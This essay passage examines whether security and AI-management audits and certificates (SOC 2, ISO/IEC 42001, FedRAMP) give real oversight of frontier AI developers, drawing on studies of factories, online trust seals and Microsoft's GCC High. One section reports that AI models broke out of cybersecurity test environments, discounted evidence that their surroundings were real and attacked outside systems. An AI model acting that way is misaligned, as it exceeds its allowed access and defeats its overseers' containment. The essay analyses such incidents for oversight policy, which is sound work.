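A defender of routine audits could reply that these problems concern the cheap end of the market. Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate comes from Schellman, whose staff have criticized template reports, and EY CertifyPoint has certified Google. Neither firm needs to sell hurried reports to startups, and both would suffer badly if they signed a false report on a famous client.

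This is a good reply to the specific charge of copied reports, and nothing in the Delve affair suggests that the large developers' audits are shams. It is a weaker reply to the general worry about auditors' dependence on their clients, because an established firm that is unlikely to invent a test may still accept a narrow scope or give a valued client the benefit of the doubt. The Gujarat results also suggest that a firm's honesty depends partly on the terms of its work.

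The cheap end of the market may not be separate from the rest, either. Delve says the auditors in its network are established firms that other compliance platforms also use. If so, any failings by those auditors could affect many companies that never bought Delve's software.

Developers also rely on suppliers whose auditors they didn't choose. A developer with an excellent auditor might give sensitive data to a contractor, and the contractor might use a software tool from a company with a worthless SOC 2 report. Mercor's breach shows how an attack can travel along such a chain, whether or not any audit was at fault. An overseer worried about the theft of model weights would have reason to ask who audited the suppliers with access to the developer's systems.

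### Comparing the remedies

Rotation, which forces a company to change auditors every few years, is the least promising remedy by itself. Gujarat required rotation when 29% of audits falsely reported compliance. A plant that has to replace a lenient auditor can look for another lenient one, and the old auditor can use its reputation for leniency to find new clients. For frontier AI, every change would also give a new group of outsiders access to the developer's secrets, and they would spend months learning its systems.

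Central assignment deals with the cause more directly, because the developer can't reward or dismiss the auditor. A public body could choose a firm that has the right skills and no shares in the developer. Choosing at random would add little when there are perhaps three suitable firms. The developer should be able to object to an auditor with a conflict of interest, but the public body should decide whether the objection is valid. Developers will already fund New York's new office, so they could pay for audits in a similar way, but the state would need a new law to require the audits.

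Developers would probably resist giving an unreleased model to a firm they hadn't chosen. Their security concerns would be reasonable, though they would also have an interest in choosing their own auditors. The public body would therefore need to vet auditors and could require them to work on the developer's premises.

Back-checks work even where the company still chooses its auditor, though Duflo and colleagues expect them to be weaker there than where auditors are assigned. The people who do them should not compete for the original audits, so in Gujarat colleges did them. For frontier AI, a government institute or a university team with suitable clearance could do them.

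Under public inspection, an official body reads auditors' files and can punish them. The PCAOB, the American overseer of public-company auditors, found that one small firm and its partner had relied too heavily on what company managers told them. It fined them $40,000, revoked the firm's registration and barred the partner, with a chance to reapply after two years. Critics see a similar fault in hurried SOC 2 work, but peer review's usual follow-up is far lighter than these penalties.

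The threat of inspection evidently doesn't keep every auditor honest, even in the United States, which has a public inspector. In 2024, American regulators permanently banned the accounting firm of Donald Trump's media company after an investigation found that it had been copying earlier audits (Gerut, 2024, *The accounting firm that Trump hired for his media firm’s IPO*). The Securities and Exchange Commission called the firm a "sham auditing mill" (Armstrong Teasdale, 2024, *Auditor Fraud Scandal Further Highlights Need to Properly Vet Audit Firms*).

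The right combination of assigned auditors and back-checks depends on the number of audits. Nobody is likely to assign an accountant for every software company's SOC 2 report, but the AICPA or a state board could send someone to repeat the tests behind a small random sample. Frontier developers are few enough for a public body to assign every auditor and have a second team repeat part of the work each time. If only one measure is politically possible, back-checks are probably the better start because they would show how large the problem is.

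## Whether audited companies change their conduct or only their paperwork

When auditors in Gujarat began reporting pollution truthfully, the plants cut their emissions. SOC 2 and ISO auditors mostly examine controls and don't measure harm, so the value of their audits for frontier AI oversight depends partly on how companies change their conduct between visits.

Nobody seems to have measured whether audits change an AI developer's conduct or only its paperwork. But researchers have debated the general question for half a century, and there are useful studies of factories, hospitals and online shops.

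### How paperwork and work come apart

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its departments, positions, programmes and written procedures) from its day-to-day work. They argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders regard them as proper, whereas the usual theory was that organisations build them to coordinate the work. A company without a safety programme looks negligent, so it sets one up and gains legitimacy whether or not the programme prevents accidents.

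A formal structure can also get in the way of the work. An organisation that needs the structure for its reputation but needs flexibility for its work may keep the structure and work differently in practice, which sociologists call decoupling. Close inspection would expose the difference, so people rely on what Meyer and Rowan call a "logic of confidence and good faith". For example, a developer's release committee might meet on schedule and keep minutes that satisfy an auditor, even though three executives had made the decision the week before.

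Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that organisations reshape themselves so that auditors can audit them. The work does then change, but towards whatever is easy to check. For example, a team that tests for dangerous capabilities might replace open-ended attempts to bring out bad behaviour, which are awkward to document, with a fixed set of 500 questions. Its testing would be worse even though its records were accurate.

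An unannounced visit could catch a company that ignores its own procedures, but not the team with the 500 questions, because that team follows its procedure.

### When requiring companies to plan can work

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, are more hopeful. They point out that rules can govern what a company plans, what it does or what results. A rule that every factory must fit a certain filter governs what the company does, and a limit on pollution governs the result. Management-based regulation governs the planning by requiring the company to identify its own hazards, choose its own controls and check that they work. ISO's management system standards contain much the same requirements, but without the force of law.

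A regulator can set a limit on a harm it can easily measure, and it can prescribe safeguards if companies are alike and their technology is stable. Coglianese and Lazer think that management-based regulation makes most sense when neither approach will work. That seems to be true of frontier AI, because no regulator can measure the chance that a model will help to cause an epidemic. The leading developers work in fairly similar ways, but their methods change too quickly for a fixed list of safeguards.

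The difficulty is that the company has to look hard for problems and then fix them, and either may be against its interests. Coglianese and Lazer treat this as two decisions. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the company's net gain from carrying out the plan, which it learns only by planning. Without any enforcement, the company plans if it expects *M* to exceed *C*, and carries out the plan if *M* turns out to be positive. This gives four cases:

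| | Company gains by carrying out the plan | Company loses by carrying out the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Planning looks worthwhile** | No mandate needed | Enforce the carrying out |
| **Planning looks too expensive** | Enforce the planning | Enforce both |

They think the bottom right case, where the regulator has to enforce both, is probably the most common.

Enforcing only the implementation of plans, and not the planning itself, can discourage companies from planning. In one of the paper's examples, a company sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, so it would spend up to $100,000 on planning. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal something useful to the public that the regulator will make the company do, at a cost of $2 million. The expected payoff from planning then falls to minus $100,000, and the company would rather not plan.

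A frontier developer could face the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a thorough biological test has a 10% chance of showing that a model has crossed a threshold, and the resulting delay would cost $200 million. Running the test then has an expected cost of $20 million, plus the price of the test itself. New York's $1 million maximum fine for a first violation would hardly affect the calculation, even if the state treated a weak test as a violation. The developer may well test thoroughly anyway, because its staff care about the risk and a disaster would cost it far more than a delay. But a regulator who wants honest tests has to check how thoroughly the company tested as well as how it responded to the results.

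### Bad plans and cleaner meat

The United States tried management-based regulation on food in the late 1990s. Meat, poultry and fish processors had to analyse the hazards at each stage of production, set limits at the critical points and keep records.

In 2000 and 2001, the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth. According to Coglianese and Lazer, the department found significant violations at 44, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete. It had inspectors at every plant, but they could judge only whether the plant followed its food safety plan and lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said reviewing all their plants' plans could take another five years. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who reads a developer's assessment of biological risk is in much the same position as those inspectors.

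Coglianese and Lazer also explain why a company might deliberately leave hazards out. The rules rely on the company because it knows about dangers that an inspector would miss, but those are also the dangers it can most easily hide. A developer that notices strange behaviour in an unreleased model can likewise choose to report it or leave it out.

Yet salmonella in meat became about 10 to 60% less common than before the rules, depending on the product. There was no control group, so other factors may have helped, such as the department's testing of meat against set limits for bacteria. Still, if the planning rules contributed at all, plants with defective plans were among those that improved. The quality of a company's documents, whether good or poor, doesn't prove that its conduct matches.

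### Factories with an ISO certificate

ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 27001, has given researchers a better chance to compare certified and uncertified companies. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, about 4% of which were certified by the end of 2001. They measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent in violation of air pollution rules.

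Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for uncertified ones, a difference of about four days a year. After adjusting for the kinds of facility that seek certification, Potoski and Prakash estimated a larger benefit of about 25 days a year.

Adjusting for which facilities chose to join makes the effect about six times larger. This implies that the certified facilities would otherwise have done considerably worse than the rest. Facilities with middling compliance records were the most likely to join, and frequent inspections also made joining more likely. To make the adjustment, Potoski and Prakash assumed that a facility's emissions affected whether it joined but did not directly affect its compliance. They reasoned that air pollution rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting, not amounts. This is plausible, but a dirtier plant may also have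 more equipment that can break. They got similar results with several other methods, which is reassuring, although all of them used the same observational data.

*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), a companion study of more than 3,000 facilities, found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more. But *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu) cites four studies that found no relationship between the certificate and environmental performance. It also suggests that heavy polluters may seek certification to reduce public pressure and inspections, in which case certification might do little to reduce their pollution. The published version of that paper, *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (2019), covers American makers of transport equipment and concludes that encouraging certification might work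 for large firms.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Even the survival result could reflect selection, because well-run companies are more likely both to seek a certificate and to survive, and matching removes only the differences that researchers can see.

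The injury result is probably the more relevant one for AI. ISO 9001 is about product quality, and it seems to have done little for worker safety, so we should be cautious about expecting an information security standard to make a developer better at judging biological risk.

### Plants that had to plan

Self-selection is less of a problem when the law determines which companies must plan. Fourteen American states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants covered by these laws with plants elsewhere, in a sample of just over 31,000. The covered plants reduced their toxic releases by more and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which also uses differences in when states adopted their programmes, finds strong evidence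 that such programmes can affect pollution.

Plants couldn't opt in to these laws to look good unless they moved. But the states that chose to pass them may have been ones where pollution would have fallen faster anyway. Massachusetts required plants to write plans but not to carry them out, and about 80% of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of their projects. The state credits its law with part of a large fall in toxic emissions, but Coglianese and Lazer note that many neighbouring states without comparable laws also did better than the national average.

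The plants also reported their own releases, and only for chemicals they used above a certain threshold. If a plant uses 10,100 pounds of a chemical and the threshold is 10,000, a cut of 101 pounds can remove its entire release from the statistics. Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, report that this could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts, which is a serious problem but would still leave most of the decline. Anyone who judges AI developers by the number of incidents they report should expect a similar problem.

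The evidence for compulsory planning is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence for voluntary certificates, which is more encouraging for the frameworks that California and the EU now require than for SOC 2. Even so, Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, doubt that the benefits of such strategies are large or reliable enough to make them society's main protection against pollution.

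### An online shop full of holes

Card companies require shops that take card payments to meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. Large merchants need an on-site audit, but most online shops only fill in a questionnaire and pass a quarterly remote scan by a commercial service.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao built an online shop with 35 deliberate security flaws for *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020). A remote scanner could in principle detect 29 of the flaws, and the rules required a shop to fix 26 of those 29 to pass. The researchers ordered scans from six services, fixed only what each service insisted on, and rescanned until the shop passed.

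| Scanning service | Officially approved | Price | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified a shop that still sent sensitive information over an unencrypted connection. None detected the planted SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker send commands to the database through a login form. Some services noticed that outsiders could reach the database but passed the shop even though this should have meant automatic failure. Scanner 4 used the same scanning technology as Scanner 1 at about a sixth of the price, so price was a poor guide to quality.

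The approved services had to pass a supervised test on a site with known flaws before they could sell scans. Passing such a test evidently doesn't guarantee good work for paying customers, which matters when governments accredit AI auditors.

Rahaman and colleagues then ran light checks on 1,203 real online shops and found at least one disqualifying violation at 86% of them. They did not compare these shops with similar shops outside the scheme, so the requirement may have improved security without bringing many shops up to the standard. The experiment also doesn't cover on-site audits, which are closer to a SOC 2 examination. Remote scans are more like the automated checks in FedRAMP 20x, although those run inside the provider's systems and have access to much more.

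### Security spending at hospitals

Some evidence from American hospitals suggests that how well a security measure works may depend on when and why an organisation adopts it. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, found that healthcare organisations that invested before an incident had fewer security failures than those that waited for one. The benefit was smaller when outside pressure had prompted the investment.

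*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst et al., 2017) followed more than 5,000 hospitals and found that security technology did less to prevent breaches at those it classed as symbolic adopters. It inferred this status from characteristics such as size, age and ownership, not from observing staff, so the label is a fairly indirect measure of commitment. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) examined practice more directly. It found that among facilities with the same ISO 14001 certificate, those that implemented the standard poorly had worse environmental performance than those that implemented it well.

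There seems to be no comparable study of SOC 2 and security breaches. Such a study would be hard to do, because the reports are confidential and companies that buy an audit differ from those that don't. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for a long-term study.

### Which of these conditions hold at AI developers

The facilities in the ISO 14001 studies were already subject to air pollution law, and inspectors visited them and could impose penalties. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the certificate would still work if the law were weaker. Frontier developers face no comparable inspectors in California, so the results may apply better to the EU than to California.

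Security is easier to measure than most frontier risks. A company can count the days an old account stayed open, and it can hire a team to try to steal a dummy copy of the weights. If the team succeeds in March and fails in September, security has probably improved. Companies have no similar measure for the risk of a catastrophe, which may be zero for years and then very large.

Management's commitment also varies by subject. A developer loses a lot of money if a competitor gets its weights, so a security audit mostly requires measures it already wants to take. But it may not want to pay for stopping the most capable states, which could cost more than it would ever lose from a theft, because much of the harm would fall on other people. With a release decision, the company's interests and the public's can conflict from the start, and an auditor who checks that the release committee met will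 not resolve that conflict.

It's unclear whether SOC 2 counts as a voluntary investment in Kwon and Johnson's sense. No law requires it, but a developer that can't sell to banks without a report is still under outside pressure. Anthropic sought its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate early, which could reflect an interest in managing AI risk or in the announcement. An outsider could learn more by asking what the company changed while preparing for the audit. The audit affected conduct if the company separated two jobs or cut off a team's access to the weights, but probably didn't if the company only wrote a policy describing what people already did.

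How often someone has to check depends on what they are checking. Coglianese and Lazer observe that an occasional visit is enough to confirm that a company has bought expensive equipment, while routine practices may need an inspector on site almost continuously. An annual audit could confirm that a developer has installed hardware to protect its weights, but it is less useful for checking whether anyone reads an unreleased model's alerts at night. A SOC 2 Type 2 examination provides better evidence than a single visit because a company can't easily stage a whole year of records, but the company still knows what the accountant will ask for.

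Rahaman's method suggests an inexpensive improvement. With the consent of a few senior people, a public body could plant an unauthorised account in a developer's systems and see how long the company takes to find it and whether the auditor notices. It could also test model evaluators by giving them a model with a hidden dangerous behaviour. An evaluator who misses the planted behaviour may also miss a real one. The planted behaviour would have to resemble real ones, or evaluators would only learn to find planted ones.

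### Models that broke out of their tests

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had also behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. OpenAI called its own incident a "warning shot".

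Both companies hold SOC 2 Type 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but the product lists in their SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 scopes don't show that an auditor examined the machines used for cybersecurity tests. We therefore can't conclude that the audits failed. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor may have looked at how the companies plan and approve tests, but that is not the same as checking that a particular test machine was offline on a particular day.

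Even if the machines were in scope, an incident alone wouldn't prove that the auditor had done poor work. Somebody could have changed the network settings the day after the auditor left, or the auditor could have drawn a fair sample that missed the faulty machine. The auditor would be at fault if the company had a control for isolating its tests and the auditor reported that it worked when records available at the time showed that it didn't.

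A single incident is also weak evidence about whether audits reduce risk. If audits cut a company's yearly chance of a serious incident from 30% to 20%, that would be an excellent result. Yet the chance of at least one incident a year among ten audited companies would still be about 89%, assuming incidents are independent, compared with 97% without audits. In either case, newspaper readers would see an incident at one of the ten companies nearly every year.

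Researchers would normally test this by comparing audited companies with unaudited ones, as Potoski and Prakash did with factories. That is hardly possible with frontier AI developers, because there are few of them and the leading ones undergo much the same audits. Researchers might instead compare systems inside one company, for example by checking whether network faults are rarer on machines within the audit's scope than on machines outside it. But the company would need to share its fault records, and it probably put its best-run systems in scope, which would bias the comparison.

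Routine auditors at least know how to look for this kind of misconfiguration. Network isolation is an ordinary security control, and a developer could add its test machines to the SOC 2 scope next year. Before every cybersecurity test, a script on the machine could try to reach an outside address and block the test if it connected. An accountant could then check the log for every test that year. This would catch a connection that someone had left open by mistake, but not a capable model that found a way out that the testers had not thought of and the script did not check.

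## How buyers and policymakers read more into a certificate than it says

A reader of an accountant's report on a developer's controls can come away believing something the accountant never examined. This false assurance can arise even when nobody cheats, the testing is thorough, and the report is accurate.

This misreading tends to develop through steps that each look reasonable. An auditor finds that one service met certain security requirements over a certain period. The report is long and technical, so the company puts a badge on its website. Buyers with hundreds of suppliers to compare make the badge a condition of purchase. When someone later asks whether the product might be dangerous in a different way, colleagues can answer that it has already been reviewed, and nobody investigates further.

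A certificate may have little to do with a new risk, as the American government's adoption of ChatGPT shows. OpenAI's service received FedRAMP authorisation at the Moderate level in April 2026. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, also runs a discount programme called OneGov, and companies need FedRAMP certification to take part, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public on 9 July, and agencies could use them a day later under the existing certification. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was among the models that broke out of a test environment that summer and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

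FedRAMP certifies the cloud service, and the attack isn't evidence that ChatGPT Enterprise leaks agencies' data. So, unsurprisingly, the service still had its pilot certification in November (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). But an official would have been wrong to take that certification to mean that the government had examined the new model.

Some people also mistakenly think that buyers must require certification. Edwards (2026) reports in *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* that the Department of Veterans Affairs had to clarify in July 2026 that a company can win one of its cloud contracts without already holding a FedRAMP certification.

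### What a pass is worth

Imagine 200 developers, of whom 100 are careful and 100 are careless. An auditor examines them all, and 95 of the careful ones pass. The value of a pass then depends on how many careless developers pass too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a developer who passed is careful:

P(careful | pass) = P(pass | careful) × P(careful) / P(pass)

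If 20 of the careless developers pass, 95 of the 115 passes belong to careful developers, so a pass raises the chance that a developer is careful from 50% to 83%. If 80 careless developers pass, there are 175 passes, and the chance rises only to 54%.

| What the reader wants to know | Careless developers that pass | Chance of being careful after a pass | Chance of being careful after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
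| Does the company protect customers' data? | 20% | 83% | 6% |
| Does the company control catastrophic risk? | 80% | 54% | 20% |

These numbers are invented, but both rows could describe the same SOC 2 report. A company that is careless with data leaves old accounts open, and the accountant checks for those. A company that is careless about catastrophic risk runs weak tests for biological weapons, which the accountant doesn't check, so most such companies pass. A few may fail because they are disorganised in general, so a pass is still some evidence that a company is careful about catastrophic risk, but readers are wrong to apply the 83% to that question.

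In the second row, a failure is more informative than a pass because it lowers the chance from 50% to 20%. A regulator would be right to take notice when a frontier developer fails a routine audit, even though a pass should provide little reassurance about catastrophic risk.

Additional certificates add limited evidence that a developer is careful, because SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and FedRAMP audits examine many of the same controls and omit the same model tests. A company that can pass one can probably pass the others. Passing four audits like the one in the second row would raise the chance that a developer was careful to about 67% if the audits were independent. Because they overlap, the true figure would stay much closer to 54%.

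The example also assumes that every developer goes through the audit. If companies can choose, a certificate might even be a bad sign.

### Online trust seals

In the early 2000s, websites could buy a seal to reassure visitors about privacy. The best-known seller was TRUSTe. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, found that sites with its seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one.

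The conference version, Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), explains how he measured this. For about half a million of the most popular websites, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested sites automatically. The software entered a fresh email address into each form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

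| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Complicated sites have more ways to fail such tests, and they may also be more likely to buy a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or email forms, and TRUSTe-certified sites still did worse. He also adjusted for the sites' popularity and got the same result.

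His explanation is adverse selection, in which the people most eager to accept an offer are the ones it is least meant for. An honest shop gains a little from a seal, but a site that plans to bombard its visitors with email gains more, because it needs trust it hasn't earned. Thorough checks would deter such a site from applying, but TRUSTe, which was paid by the sites it certified, relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and had withdrawn only two certifications in ten years.

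The problem seems to have grown with time. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006 were. The 2006 figure is lower than the one in the table because the list includes less popular sites. Edelman had no record of how the sites behaved in earlier years and assumed that they had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them, so the trend is less certain than the comparison in the table.

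TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Both statements are compatible with Edelman's findings, because a site could improve its privacy policy and still send its users hundreds of emails a week, which TRUSTe's rules didn't forbid. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, accepts that the two sets of standards differ, and it may be unfair to judge a seal by tests it never promised to apply. But visitors who saw the word "trust" beside a registration form probably weren't thinking about that difference.

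BBBOnLine, the competing seal, examined applicants in more detail. Its sites did better than average, though the difference could be chance because only three were bad. BBBOnLine was also slow, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants. A strict certifier can struggle to survive beside a lenient one if customers can't tell them apart.

Adverse selection of this kind is less of a worry among the leading AI developers, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold much the same certificates. But for the same reason, the certificates hardly help anyone choose between them. If half of developers are careful and all of them pass, a developer that passes still has a 50% chance of being careful.

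### Microsoft's GCC High

Buyers sometimes rely on a certificate that doesn't exist yet. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported in 2026 how this happened with Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. Its account drew on internal memos, emails and minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

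An outside assessor and the Justice Department evaluated Microsoft's GCC High, and the department adopted it in early 2020. FedRAMP then listed it on its Marketplace as "in process" and began its own review in April. The reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the service encrypts and decrypts data as it moves between servers. Microsoft said this was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with email. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out the details the reviewers wanted. Amazon and Google routinely supplied such details, according to members of the FedRAMP team.

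A former reviewer says that the two firms Microsoft hired as assessors, Coalfire and then Kratos, also had doubts, and privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that they could hardly get enough information for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to use this back channel because it knew that they might not criticise a paying client in an official report. Kratos officially recommended the product, so an agency that read only the formal assessment would have seen the recommendation and not the warning.

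In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the process and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted authorisation. Microsoft protested, and the Justice Department took its side. A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which finished reviewing two of the many services in the package. The team found basic problems in how Microsoft scanned for and fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

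FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024. It attached conditions and a cover report warning agencies of unknown risks. According to the team's summary, refusing would have affected several agencies already using the product.

Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation", fixed problems where possible and has since met the conditions. It also says FedRAMP never sent it the 2024 team's criticisms. John Bergin, who handled the talks for the company, admitted that its diagrams weren't what the reviewers wanted but blamed the lack of any standard for drawing them. Kratos stands by its assessment, denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully examine, and says Microsoft submitted every diagram the rules required. Coalfire declined to answer questions. The GSA didn't answer questions about GCC High, but said that FedRAMP has since strengthened its oversight and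 that assessors who find problems should state them formally.

The reviewers reported that they couldn't tell whether GCC High was secure, and a certifier in that position should normally withhold the certificate. FedRAMP did so in 2023, so it evidently had the power to refuse. But refusing became more disruptive over the years. In early 2020, a refusal would have inconvenienced one department. By 2024, it would have disrupted several agencies and worried defence contractors, whose own contracts required products that met FedRAMP's standards. The product's wide use had become a reason to approve it, even though the evidence for its security had hardly improved.

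A regulator of frontier AI could end up in the same position if it reviews models after release. In the EU, the AI Office normally receives a developer's Model Report by the day of release, so it may still be reading the report when millions of people are using the model. Government customers could add to the pressure. A ProPublica follow-up notes that agencies could get ChatGPT for $1 and Google's Gemini for 47 cents under deals announced in 2025. A newer federal agreement with OpenAI runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028.

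But a regulator could order an AI developer to go back to the previous model, an option FedRAMP lacked, and most users would keep a working service. This would be much easier than removing an email system from the Justice Department, as long as the previous model is still available and doesn't have the same fault. It would also help if agencies had to wait for the review before adopting a product widely, since the GCC High problem arose because agencies were allowed to use the product during the review.

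### How much FedRAMP can check

ProPublica reports that FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Former employees described the program as little more than a rubber stamp, which the GSA disputes.

FedRAMP's output has nevertheless risen. In its first 13 years, just over 350 services completed the process, and FedRAMP (2025) says that final authorisation was taking more than a year, and sometimes nearly two. In the 2025 fiscal year, FedRAMP completed 144 authorisations and cleared its backlog.

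If two dozen people each work 1,800 hours a year, they have about 43,000 hours in total. They would need about 69,000 to give each of 144 services the 480 hours that the first GCC High review took, and in that review the reviewers didn't get past Microsoft's email product. Most services are simpler than Microsoft's, and the automated checks in FedRAMP 20x should save a lot of time, so the higher output may be a real improvement. But a staff of this size can't examine many difficult products closely, so it has to trust the provider and the assessor the provider pays.

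The GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. This division of labour would be sensible if agencies had the staff to assess services, but ProPublica reports that they often don't. An agency may then assume that FedRAMP has judged the service, while FedRAMP assumes that the agency will.

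### Faster approval for AI services

In August 2025, FedRAMP began to give priority to conversational AI services for federal workers. FedRAMP (2025) set five conditions. A service had to:

- offer business features such as single sign-on
- keep customers' data separate
- have demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers
- be on a GSA purchasing schedule
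- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months

ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list. None of the conditions concerns what a model can do or how well its safeguards work.

Officials announcing the policy emphasised speed. Stephen Ehikian, then the GSA's deputy administrator, said the new process cut the wait from months to a few weeks and gave a deeper understanding of companies' security (GSA, 2025). Faster approval doesn't necessarily weaken the check, since much of the old delay came from queues and paperwork.

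The larger risk is in how people describe the result. In the same announcement, Josh Gruenbaum, another GSA official, called the reviews a critical step towards getting "trusted AI tools" into use across government. "Trusted" could mean that the service keeps data secure, which FedRAMP assesses, but a reader could also take it to mean that the model itself is safe, which is outside FedRAMP's assessment.

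Developers use similar language. When OpenAI announced its FedRAMP Moderate authorisation, it told agencies that they no longer had to choose between cutting-edge AI and "trusted deployment environments". The rest of the announcement covers security, privacy and governance, and leaves each agency to decide whether to use the service, so it describes what FedRAMP does fairly accurately. Anthropic went further and presented its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence of its commitment to AI safety. Of these examples, this comes closest to using a certificate as evidence of safety, though Anthropic was describing its commitment and its management of risk. None of these statements presents a certificate as proof that a model can't help to cause a catastrophe.

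Nor is it clear that certificates have made lawmakers complacent about frontier AI. California passed SB 53 months after Anthropic announced its ISO certificate, and neither it nor New York's law nor the EU's accepts a certificate as compliance. If the badges had persuaded legislators that somebody was already checking for catastrophic risk, these laws would be hard to explain. (They might have been stronger without the badges, but there is no way to observe that.)

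In 1999, the Federal Trade Commission endorsed private seal programmes, specifically citing TRUSTe, as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. Ten years later, Edelman suggested that the FTC might reconsider its endorsement. A government can therefore mistake a seal for oversight, and is probably most tempted to do so where there isn't yet a law.

### Legal protection for following a standard

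Some lawmakers have gone beyond citing standards and given companies legal protection for following them. Texas's AI act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects a company that substantially complies with an AI risk-management framework from NIST or with another recognised national or international framework. ISO/IEC 42001 could plausibly qualify.

Lawyers describe the strength of this protection differently. DLA Piper (2025) calls it a safe harbour, which bars a court from finding the company liable. Best Lawyers describes a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning the state can still win by proving the company was careless. The clause DLA Piper quotes ends by referring to "an internal review process", so following the framework may protect a company only if it discovered its own violation that way. Either way, a company needs records to show what it did. The state's attorney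 general can demand information about a system, including its training data, known limitations and safeguards.

Colorado's version never came into force. Its 2024 act would have let companies that use AI for important decisions about people show reasonable care through a programme consistent with NIST's framework (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026) or, according to LawFuel, ISO/IEC 42001. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The new law drops both the duty to run a risk-management programme and the special defences (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

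Neither state wrote its protection with catastrophic risk in mind. Colorado's act dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Texas law covers a short list of harmful uses, however powerful the model is, according to Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*. A developer couldn't use the Texas clause as a defense against a penalty under California's SB 53.

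The worry is that a future frontier law might copy the idea. Legal protection gives companies a good reason to adopt a framework early, and it works well where following the framework reduces the harm in question. But a company can follow ISO/IEC 42001 faithfully, run a weak biological test and accept the risk based on the result. If compliance were a complete defence, a court would have to treat the 54% in the earlier example as if it were 100%. A rebuttable presumption would do less damage, because the state could still call an expert to show that the test was too easy.

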